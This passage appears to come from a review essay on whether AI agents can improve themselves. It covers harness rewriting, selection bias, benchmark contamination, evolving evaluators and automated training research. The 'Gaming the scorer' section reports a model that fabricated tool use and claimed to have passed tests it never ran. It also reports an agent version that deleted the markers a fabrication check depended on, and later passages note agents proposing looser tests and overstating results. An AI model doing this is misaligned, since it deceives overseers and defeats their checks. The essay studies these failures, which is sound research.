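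More importantly, GPT-6 Astra, which does the research, is the same model at hour 23 as at hour 1, and the small model it improves never does any of the research. So CoEvoBench shows how quickly a fixed improver runs out of useful ideas, but doesn't test whether an improver that was itself getting better could keep making gains. It does show that access to the weights isn't enough by itself to sustain them.

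*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found a similar weakness in a less controlled setting. After some disappointing pilots, the researchers gave Claude Fable 5 the full logs and asked it to fix the harness. It put too much weight on a single example, made sweeping changes and swapped rules around, but didn't seem to address the main problems. In the study's main experiments, as Salvaggio describes them, agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers, and the people who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents could do the engineering but didn't recognise when an approach had failed and they should start over. Self-improvement depends heavily on that skill because most proposed changes to a working system don't help.

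### Rewriting the harness or just trying again

Even a real gain from harness rewriting may be a poor use of money. A self-rewriting system attempts its test tasks many times as it searches, and an agent with an ordinary harness would also do better if it could make several attempts at each task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two approaches with equal budgets. (This is a different team from the one behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine.)

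The experiment used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three models and a budget of five attempts per task. The agent could use this budget to make five separate attempts, to revise one attempt four times, or to rewrite the harness, either once for all the tasks or separately for each task. The table shows averages over the three models. In the left column, the agent had no access to the tests and had to settle on one answer. In the right column, it could use the tests, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

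| Method | Without tests, one final answer | With tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Revising the answer | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Rewriting one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Rewriting the harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

A single attempt with the starting harness scored about 68%, so without tests, rewriting one harness for all tasks was slightly worse than leaving it unchanged. In both columns, a simpler method scored higher.

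One possible advantage of a better harness is that a developer pays for it only once, whereas making five attempts per task costs five times as much on every future task. But this works only if the harness helps on tasks that weren't used to develop it. To test this, Wang and colleagues rewrote the harness using 45 tasks, chose a version using 10 more and tested it on the other 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the rewrite.

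Terminal-Bench may be a poor test for gains, though, because a model with a command line and a short prompt can already solve most of the tasks within its reach, which leaves little for a harness to add. So Wang and colleagues also tried ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games whose rules the agent has to work out for itself. The score measures how efficiently the agent completes levels compared with humans.

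Rewriting the harness helped a great deal here. With an ordinary fixed harness, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 across 25 games. It reached 59.3 when it could update its memory as it played, and 77.5 when it could also write tools and skills. With all three, it beat the fixed harness on 19 games and lost on four. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 21.1 to 38.2. The gains were smaller on five longer strategy and simulation games, with Opus 4.8 rising from 48.3 to 54.7. In these experiments the agent rewrote the harness for the game it was playing, so they don't show that the new harness would help with a different game.

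In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a different method to separate better design from extra computation. They gave the starting harness as much computation as the rewritten one used and measured how much of the improvement that reproduced. Across 21 cases with a significant gain, extra computation accounted for 14% of the gain on average, and tricks that exploited the benchmark accounted for another 54%.

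The averages combine very different results. In a creativity test that rewards long and varied lists of answers, extra computation explained between 49% and 100% of the gain. On SWE-bench Verified it explained at most 23%, and more than half of each gain remained after both corrections. But two of the five harnesses that improved their SWE-bench search scores did worse than the starting harness on held-out tasks, so the gain that remains after the corrections is only an upper limit on real progress.

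### Copies of one model tend to agree

Salvaggio doubts that running many agents at once will find many more improvements, because the agents are usually copies of one model with the same training and so converge on the same choices. Recursive growth would need more varied input. Salvaggio compares a closed system to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, with each echo feeding the next until only noise remains.

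The comparison is a bit overstated for coding agents, because when an agent runs a program that crashes, the error message is new information from outside the model. But the ideas for what to try next still come from the same model, and some good evidence supports Salvaggio's point there.

Bobadilla-Suarez pooled 30 agents, made from two Claude models with three kinds of feedback and five runs of each. On 23 of the 55 tasks, more than half of the agents failed, so a majority vote couldn't have been right. In every round, there was at least one task that all 30 failed. Choosing the best answer from a group doesn't raise the highest score the agents can reach either, because the group can do no better on this measure than its best member, though it reaches that score faster. Agents from different companies might fail on different tasks, but Bobadilla-Suarez didn't test that.

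Ding and colleagues found the same convergence in proposed improvements. In one mathematics benchmark, 21 of 35 multiple-choice questions included the same oddly worded option, and it was correct every time. Three different systems for rewriting harnesses all detected this pattern and added instructions for the agent to pick that option. The instructions were in different places (code, a skill file and a prompt), but Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the edits in all three systems.

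Shared training may not be the whole explanation, because any capable model would probably find a pattern that reveals 60% of the answers. In *RSIGym*, agents built on Claude, DeepSeek and GPT models also wrote harnesses that addressed similar failures, although Claude agents spent more time on diagnosis and GPT agents began training earlier. If different models keep finding the same fixes, they may approach problems in similar ways, or there may be only a few good fixes to find. Either would limit how far the gains can go.

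### Ways around the ceiling

People who expect more from self-rewriting systems reply that new tools expand what an agent can do. The ARC-AGI-3 results are the best support for this. The agents wrote tools that compared successive frames and marked routes, and some of these tools let them solve games that no other setup had solved. On one game, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 11.8 with the fixed harness, 1.5 with memory updates alone and 100 with its own tools and skills. A fixed model can therefore have much unused ability, at least on unfamiliar tasks.

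Stored versions can also help a search escape dead ends, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive did. *Organon* (2026) lets an agent revise the search procedure itself. In one geometry problem, the best result didn't improve for 35 attempts, until the agent began giving each follow-up attempt a time limit based on how much time its parent had used. In another mathematical problem, the best result didn't improve for 41 attempts, until the agent started showing its workers the code of the strongest rival solutions. A lucky attempt can also end a plateau, so the timing doesn't prove that each revision caused the improvement. But plateaus ended after revisions on several problems, which makes luck less likely to explain them all.

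Neither reply removes the ceiling, which is the best a system can do with its current model. Better tools and a better search help the system get closer to that ceiling, and this may take a long time and produce very large gains, but only a new model changes the ceiling. According to Wang and colleagues, the designers of the harness behind the ARC-AGI-3 experiments report a perfect score on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5, where Opus 4.8 had reached 77.5 after rewriting its harness. The budgets may have differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the new model seems to have raised the score at least as much as the last stretch of harness work did.

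A better model may also get more out of the same freedom to rewrite. STOP improved with GPT-4 and got worse with weaker models. Bobadilla-Suarez cites a more recent case in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This process beat fixed procedures with a strong model but lost to them with a medium-strength one. Each new model could therefore restart gains that were running out, though when a loop's weights are frozen, the new model has to come from outside the loop.

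## What does a higher score prove?

A new model can lift a loop's score past its old ceiling, but this matters only if the score measures something worth having. The loop keeps any code change that raises its score. The narrow-score objection is that the score can rise without much gain in general ability. The new version of the code may fit the particular tasks in the test or exploit flaws in the scoring function, or the test may be a poor measure of the skill people care about. Luck can also raise the score, and it makes the other problems harder to detect.

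### The luckiest of 80 versions

Suppose a loop makes 80 versions of an agent, and none of the edits has any effect. Every version has a 30% chance of solving each of 50 test tasks, so the average version solves 15. The luckiest of the 80 typically solves about 23. A graph of the best score so far would climb from around 30% to 46%, which looks like steady self-improvement. On fresh tasks, that luckiest version would fall back to about 30%.

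This is selection bias, which arises because the loop uses the same results to choose the winner and to report how good it is. Larger tests reduce the bias. With 200 tasks per version, the luckiest of the 80 would score about 38%. The bias is also smaller when tasks differ a lot in difficulty. If the agent always solves the same 15 tasks and never solves the other 35, every version scores exactly 15.

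Real experiments show the same pattern. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, started with an agent that solved 14 of 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. After up to 30 self-edits, a loop that relied on scores produced a version that solved 19. When they ran both agents three times on the full set of 89 tasks, each averaged 26.0, so none of the gain remained. Selection bias probably also explains part of the seven-point gap that Zhang and colleagues found between their best agent's scores on its search tasks and on the full Polyglot benchmark.

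### Gains that stay with the tasks

Even when luck plays no part in a higher score, the agent may have improved only at its test tasks. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, tested this with the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM). Both systems used results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their search. The researchers then tested the final agents on two other benchmarks, and did the same with their own system, ELITE, which uses no task results during its search. The table gives averages over three runs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

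| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The DGM and HGM gained 27 to 28 points on the tasks that guided them and almost nothing on other tasks. This is good evidence for the first part of the objection. The DGM did much better in its original transfer tests, perhaps because its first agent was so weak that basic repairs helped on every benchmark. The new result depends somewhat on the model. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, both systems gained six points on SWE-bench Verified and HGM gained eight on Polyglot, though each had only one run.

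ELITE gained nearly as much on SWE-bench Pro without using any results from that benchmark's tasks, so a gain of that size doesn't require fitting to those tasks. In one ELITE run, the first seven edits were all different, and six of the seven resulting agents scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, compared with 60.0% for the starting harness. Either the starting harness had a weakness on this benchmark that many edits could fix, or its score was partly bad luck. Neither possibility explains why the DGM and HGM improved so little elsewhere.

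Even a held-out test has a weakness, because the model may have seen the tasks in training. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly for this reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the tasks come from public code that many companies use as training data. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

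Memorised answers inflate a self-rewriting system's score more than the measured improvement. The DGM used the same Claude model on SWE-bench throughout, so memory alone can't explain the rise in its score from 20% to 50%. But a better harness may help the model use what it remembers, and on these tasks that is hard to distinguish from better programming.

### Gaming the scorer

The DGM produced a clear case of reward hacking when Zhang and colleagues gave it a different goal, which was to find an agent that didn't fabricate tool use. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one log, it reported passing six tests that it had never run. The harness put a marker in the log whenever a tool really ran, and the scoring function counted a fabrication if that marker appeared in the model's own writing.

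Over 150 rounds, one version scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Another scored 2.0 after two edits, but it hadn't fixed the underlying fault. The scoring function relied on markers to detect fabrications, and this version had removed the code that wrote them, despite instructions not to change the markers.

A held-out test wouldn't have caught this, because without the markers the version could pass the fabrication check on any set of tasks. Somebody had to look at the code or at what the agent actually did.

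Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the checking functions from the agent, and they report that cheating was more common when the functions were visible. The agent could still cheat by editing the markers that the check relied on.

Fu and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem. The model that diagnosed failures sometimes proposed relaxing the test, such as by allowing longer time limits or more retries. The researchers limited which files the agent could edit and rejected any change to the test code, and no such change reached their final experiments. Such restrictions work well for loopholes that people foresee. Reward hacking can also fall as a loop runs, as it did in AIDE² while the agents improved.

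### When the test is a poor measure

OpenAI's other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was that many of its tests were faulty. Engineers audited 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the audited tasks. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a function name that the task description didn't give. Others checked for work that the description hadn't asked for. In one case, the description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests covered three.

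That makes 82 faulty tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which also mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks had errors. Once an agent has solved nearly all the sound tasks, most further gains have to come from the faulty ones. A loop would then favour versions of the agent that are good at guessing hidden function names.

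People may also reject code that passes the tests. METR (2026) paid maintainers of three of the benchmark's twelve software projects to review patches by five models, from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, along with the original human fixes. The maintainers judged many of the AI patches that passed the tests not good enough to merge. Maintainers usually also care whether code is readable and fits the rest of the project, but a loop that scores agents only on tests does not select for those qualities.

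The DGM's higher score is therefore strong evidence that the final agent passes more tests of this kind, weaker evidence that it is a better software engineer, and very little evidence about its general ability.

### Can a loop with a fixed test be open-ended?

In their July 2026 survey, Chen, Wang and Qu describe every self-improvement loop as a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". They argue that the quality of this signal limits how far the loop can go.

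Chen, Wang and Qu rank the available signals by reliability. Formal proof checkers come first because they don't accept false proofs. Running code against tests comes second, since a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Models acting as judges are less reliable, and a model's confidence in its own answers is the least reliable. Chen, Wang and Qu found that stronger signals tend to go with stronger self-improvement, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

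In one cited study, models criticised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of real change fell by 55% over the rounds, but adding a single outside check in round three increased it again.

They also describe a failure in which a loop keeps getting better at a problem that is no longer worth solving. Its scores wouldn't show this, even with a perfect checker.

Chen, Wang and Qu reserve the term "open-ended" for systems that change their own criteria for improvement and have no fixed outside standard. The DGM doesn't meet that definition, although its paper is subtitled "Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents". In that paper, Zhang and colleagues use the term for searching with an archive, and they acknowledge that a truly open-ended process wouldn't depend on a single objective.

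The stricter definition makes sense for a test with a maximum score, because a loop can't rank two versions that both solve every task. It is less convincing for a fixed measure with a distant limit, such as training time.

A system that can change its own test could make the test easier. *MetaRSI / RSI2* recommends improving the signal that guides the work but never changing the "anchor", a fixed check that justifies calling the result an improvement. If this is right, a system that is open-ended in the strict sense can't show by its own measures that it is improving, so someone else has to keep a test the system can't change.

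In an example from Chen, Wang and Qu's survey, an automated system for training models detected that its internal score was reaching record highs while its results on an external target stayed the same. It began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. It could detect the problem only because it had the external target for comparison.

### Red Queen: changing the evaluator

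Several research groups have tried to make the score less fixed without giving up outside checks altogether. In *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a University of Cambridge news article about one such project, the researcher Alex Iacob calls a fixed test "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past". *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that therefore improves its evaluators along with its agents.

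The search runs in stages. In each stage, one fixed AI evaluator grades all the agents' work while the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on examples with trusted answers, such as human decisions to accept or reject a paper. If a rival does better than the current evaluator on those examples, it takes over at the end of the stage. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, so it never mixes scores from different evaluators.

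To avoid rewarding lucky evaluators, the system compares cautious estimates of their accuracy:

cautious estimate = a low percentile of Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures)

The Beta distribution shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given the results so far. Its 5th percentile is about 0.64 for an evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 examples, and about 0.73 for one that is right on 80 of 100. The second ranks higher despite its lower raw score because it was tested on ten times as many examples. Ranking by the 5th percentile reduces selection bias but doesn't remove it.

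Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a similar search that kept its evaluators fixed. On DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, the Red Queen agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks and the comparison agent solved 75.0%. Both scores are multiples of 1/28, so the held-out set may contain as few as 28 tasks, in which case the lead is only two tasks. In this comparison, ordinary tests still scored the code, and the evolving reviewer provided an additional signal.

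The method is more useful for work that has no automatic test, such as writing scientific papers. Four AI reviewers judged the papers from each system:

| AI reviewer | Accepted with fixed evaluator | Accepted with Red Queen |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's reviewer | 1% | 5% |
| Reviewer from *Hyperagents* | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 86% |
| Red Queen's own reviewer | 10% | 31% |
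| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The best Red Queen writer used about five times as much computation as the comparison writer, but another version averaged 38.8% with nearly the same amount of computation as the comparison writer. No human reviewed the papers, but all four AI reviewers rated the Red Queen papers higher, so the improvement isn't just an effect of the system's own reviewer. Their acceptance rates for the same writer ranged from 5% to 86%, however, so their standards for acceptance clearly differ.

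An evolving evaluator can also be biased. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. To correct this in the Red Queen system, the researchers collected AI papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates, and it matched human decisions 80% of the time. But equal acceptance rates are the right goal only if the papers are equally good, and the experiment didn't establish that.

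The results on mathematical proofs show why outside graders matter. With Red Queen's own grader on the panel, its best prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, ahead of a fixed, human-designed prover at 4.07. Without that grader, Red Queen's prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed one 4.08. Red Queen still did better than the search with a fixed evaluator, which scored 3.60, though the uncertainty on all these averages is large.

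Red Queen makes it possible to optimise work that has no ready-made test, but it still needs human judgment. The agent doesn't control the trusted examples or the code that manages the scoring. If the examples favour the wrong thing, better evaluators will learn to reward it more accurately.

### SIFT: comparing code

SIFT, built by Fu and colleagues, reduces the number of expensive tests. After each self-edit, a judge model compares the new agent's code with that of up to ten strong earlier versions, one at a time. The judge is not given the benchmark tasks or the results.

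The system combines these wins and losses with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors. Each version *i* gets a strength *θ*ᵢ, and the chance that the judge prefers version *i* to version *j* is

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = *θ*ᵢ/(*θ*ᵢ + *θ*ⱼ)

A version with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. The search combines rankings from these comparisons with test results, and favours versions it has edited fewer times. Ten comparisons cost about 44 cents, while testing a version on 50 Polyglot tasks costs $6.

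Starting from the DGM's first agent, SIFT reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark within 30 rounds, compared with 30.7% for the DGM after 80 rounds. Three further SIFT runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. Some of this lead may come from the newer model that wrote SIFT's edits. Without a judge, SIFT reached 29.8%.

The Terminal-Bench experiment is better evidence that the judge helps. In the run with a judge, the version with the highest search score again did no better than the starting agent on the full benchmark. The version the judge preferred had a slightly lower search score but solved 36.7% of the full set, compared with 29.2% for the starting agent. The judge had read the top scorer's code and noticed that its main new feature, a tool for checking its own work, was switched off by default, which the search score did not show.

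SIFT depends heavily on the quality of its judge. A weaker judge still steered the search towards good versions, but it ranked its top five correctly in only half of the pairwise comparisons. In the strongest runs, the judge was a more capable model than the one doing the coding tasks, so some of the gain came from outside the agent. Selecting for a judge's approval may also produce code that merely looks good. Chen, Wang and Qu warn that models acting as judges become targets for optimisation, just as tests do.

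### ELITE: no task scores in the loop

ELITE goes further and runs no benchmark tasks during its search. In each round, a model studies the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements. The system applies each one to a separate copy of the agent and runs simple checks to test whether each version works and has the required parts. The model then reads the working versions, chooses changes that fit together and writes a new agent that combines them. If this agent passes stricter checks, it replaces the current one.

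In one round, for example, one version told the agent when a command failed but froze on very long outputs. Another handled long outputs but didn't report failures. The combined version did both. A loop that kept only the higher scorer would have lost one of these improvements.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an ELITE run took 4.9 hours and cost about $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the DGM and 16 hours and $30 for HGM. ELITE's gains on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot were also larger (see the earlier table). Ren and colleagues tried a variant that tested the seven versions on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best one instead of combining them. It scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but only 62.0% on Polyglot, slightly below the starting agent. This was a single run, but the result is what we would expect if the narrow-score objection is right.

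But ELITE can't tell whether a change has helped. Its checks establish only that an agent works. They are still important, because without them the average score on SWE-bench Pro stayed at about the starting level and the scores on the other two benchmarks fell well below where they started. In one run with the checks, two of the five accepted updates lowered the score on SWE-bench Pro, and most of the gain came from the first accepted update, which raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Ren and colleagues found all this out only by running the benchmarks after the search had finished.

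## Can the loop improve the model itself, and not only the code around it?

ELITE and most of the other loops rewrite only the harness, so they can't exceed the limits set by the model's weights. Changing the training code could raise those limits. A better file editor helps only the agent that has it, but a better training method improves the next model and every agent built on it. The new model may also be better at writing the training code for its successor.

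But this kind of loop is much slower, because a leading model takes months to train and costs too much for anyone to try 80 versions. So researchers give the loop something small to work on, such as a piece of low-level code or a tiny model, and then have to check whether the gains carry over to full-size training.

*AI4AI-Bench* divides the work of improving training into three levels. Systems engineering makes the hardware do the same computation faster. Data work changes what the model learns from. Algorithmic design changes how it learns, for instance through the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) or the rule that updates the weights. The paper expects most of any compounding to come from algorithmic design, because the chip limits what systems work can gain, and the supply of human text limits data work. This overstates the contrast a little, since faster code also carries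 over to later training runs on the same chips. But algorithms probably do have the most room left to improve.

### AlphaEvolve and the 1% saving

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is the best-known loop to have sped up the training of a leading model. A person starts it with a description of the problem, a simple working program and an evaluator that scores programs. In each round, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system puts earlier programs from its database into prompts for language models, which write modified versions. It then compiles and scores these versions and adds only the best correct ones to the database.

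Near-copies of one good program could soon fill the database. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve can develop several separate populations, or keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used in training Gemini by 23%. A kernel is the low-level code that tells a chip how to carry out one operation. This one multiplies huge matrices, which the chip has to do in blocks, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing them up. But Gemini's total training time fell by only about 1%.

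To see why, suppose a training run takes 100 days and spends 5 of them in one kernel. If the kernel becomes 25% faster, it needs 5/1.25 = 4 days, and the whole run takes 99. In general, if a part takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast,

share of total time saved = *p* × (1 − 1/*s*)

By this formula, Google DeepMind's two figures imply that the kernel took a little over 5% of the training time. The parts that stay the same limit the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

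| Part's share of total time | Saved if the part is 1.25 times as fast | Saved if it is 52 times as fast | Saved if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 50% |
| 90% | 18.0% | 88.3% | 90% |

Small savings can still add up. Sixty-nine successive cuts of 1% would halve the training time, but they would have to come from many different parts, because speeding up the kernel in the example could save at most four more days.

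AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write programs, and the faster kernel it wrote is used to train Gemini, so the loop does feed back into the model that drives it. But the kernel makes the next Gemini slightly cheaper to train. Gemini would become more capable only if Google spent the savings on more training, and 1% more training makes very little difference. Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said the feedback took months.

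Later published uses include mathematics, in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), and code for computing on encrypted data with Google's TPU chips (2026). These uses suggest the method is versatile, but neither improves Gemini.

### Anthropic's speed test

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

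Every model starts from the same code, so the comparison resembles a swap test. It is good evidence that later Claude models are much better than earlier ones at this kind of improvement. It doesn't show that Claude made itself better, because people directed the work that produced each new model.

Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speedup, because the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Without changing the computation, a rewrite can make code 52 times as fast only if the code starts at less than 2% of the speed the hardware allows. Engineers usually tune a leading model's code much more carefully. If that code already ran at 40% of the hardware's limit, a rewrite could make the same computation at most 2.5 times as fast. The human figure covers at most a day's work, so it doesn't show what an expert could do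 in a month.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code should be read with similar care. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative, partly because its tracking misses some of Claude's work. Its leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. Both figures count lines, which are a poor measure of work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity.

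Amdahl's law also applies when people do part of the work. If writing code were 40% of the work of building a model and Claude did all of it instantly, the whole job would go about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because Claude now produces code faster than people can review it.

### Training-speed records

Several public contests reward people for training a small model faster, and AI agents have begun to win them. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a language model with 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its prediction error falls to a fixed level. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 to 1.43 minutes.

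METR (2026) classified each record by how original its main idea was. AI agents shared credit with people for four of the records, none of which contained a deep idea. One agent did notice that the compiled code was silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR cautions that this doesn't show that agents have shallower ideas than people, because four records are too few and recent human records look much the same.

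In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) announced a new record of 77.5 seconds, down from 79.7. The company's system did better on Karpathy's autoresearch task, where it matched the model quality of Karpathy's original overnight result about 1.3 times as fast as the best solution from a public project with dozens of people and hundreds of agents. It also beat that solution when it started from deliberately basic code, but Recursive acknowledges that its models may already have learned many of the published techniques.

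A similar problem affects the 10,000-trial experiment in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). It used another version of the contest, which counts training steps instead of time and lets contestants change only the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights) and related settings. Over two weeks, Claude Opus 4.7 got the number of steps down to 2,930, compared with a human record of 2,990. But people stepped in around 100 times. A human contestant had published one of the main methods Claude used, and Claude found it only after being restarted by the researchers. When the researchers required every idea to be new, neither Claude nor OpenAI's Codex could improve on the baseline.

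In August, the company repeated the contest without internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models. The table shows the best run for some of these models.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Share of gap to human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code | – | 3,290 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% |
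| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Human record | – | 2,600 | 100% |

Fable 5's result is impressive for an agent that couldn't look anything up. It made half of its gain in the first day and took almost eight more days to make the rest. GPT-5.5 had reached about 2,950 steps in the May experiment, when it could read other contestants' code. Much of that success therefore probably came from published ideas, though GPT-5.5 also had far more time in May.

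According to Prime Intellect, the models mostly found the same ideas, and none produced a fundamentally new method. The stronger models did better because they were better experimenters. They repeated borderline tests, removed parts that no longer helped, and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the code had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. Weaker models rejected ideas after a single run, or because of bugs in their own code.

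There are signs that newer models try more substantial changes. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier quickly. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved mostly by shortening the training schedule, while Fable changed the method itself and set a record.

These contests matter for leading models only if the ideas work at much larger scale. Some do, including the Muon optimizer, which a human contestant invented for the NanoGPT speedrun and developers later used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But METR warns that tricks that help only small models probably won't work on large ones, and a contest on a small model doesn't show which ideas will transfer.

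### Can agents invent a training method?

*AI4AI-Bench* tests algorithmic design more directly. An agent gets four hours with each of the ten repositories and can check its ideas on a low-compute substitute for the real test. The evaluators then run its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with a test the agent could not access.

A score of 0.1 means that the agent matched the repository's original algorithm. Above that level,

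score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (improvement over the original)/(largest possible improvement)

Across 29 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort, the mean score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of 0.250. The scale makes these results look worse than they are, because the "largest possible improvement" often means perfection. On one task, it would require a language model to predict every word of a text with certainty. A more worrying result is that 124 of the 290 attempts scored below 0.1, which means they did worse than the original algorithm or produced no usable model.

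The improvements also varied widely by task. On supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from worked examples, the best of the 29 attempts raised the pass rate on programming problems only from 12.7% to 13.8%. On a task that trained a model to follow people's preferences, the best attempt raised the score from 42.4% to 62.2%. Picking the best of 29 attempts favours lucky results.

Of 263 submissions that made a change the researchers could classify, 141 altered only things like the length of training, the settings or which saved model to keep. Their average score was 0.126. The other 122 changed how the model learns and averaged 0.226. Stronger systems were more likely to make this kind of change, so the change itself may not have caused the higher scores. The share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 64% at the highest.

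Some of the best submissions avoided the original problem. One task was to train a model to solve puzzles by trial and error. Several agents instead generated puzzles in bulk, worked out the best move at each step and trained the model to copy those moves, which raised its success rate from 17% to 100%. The method was clever, but it works only when a program can already find the right answer, and that isn't true of most of what companies want a leading model to learn.

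*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training technique that worked as well as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents could spend thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully match the technique, even though they already knew about it.

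The 2% may understate what Fable 5 could do, because Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The Epoch study also used only one human technique, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight.

By contrast, agents can do very well against people who have little time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents develop training methods to reduce ten measurable faults in models, such as deception. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the researchers had at most eight hours each, whereas the technique in Epoch's test came from a research paper that had presumably taken months. On current evidence, agents can beat a day of expert work on a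 well-defined training problem but struggle to match a good research project.

### Research without a score

The main experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had no automatic score. The agents worked on the same questions as two unpublished papers, and the people who wrote those papers graded the results. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input no longer resembles its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each topic, with $3,000 for model calls, a separate budget for graphics processors, and full web access.

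The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Poor judgment caused most of the agents' problems. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six ways to detect changed data and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it began writing a paper arguing that no such method would work, a conclusion one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

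The agents also had an AI reviewer, which accepted none of their drafts. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. They reported their results honestly, and the researchers found no significant reward hacking.

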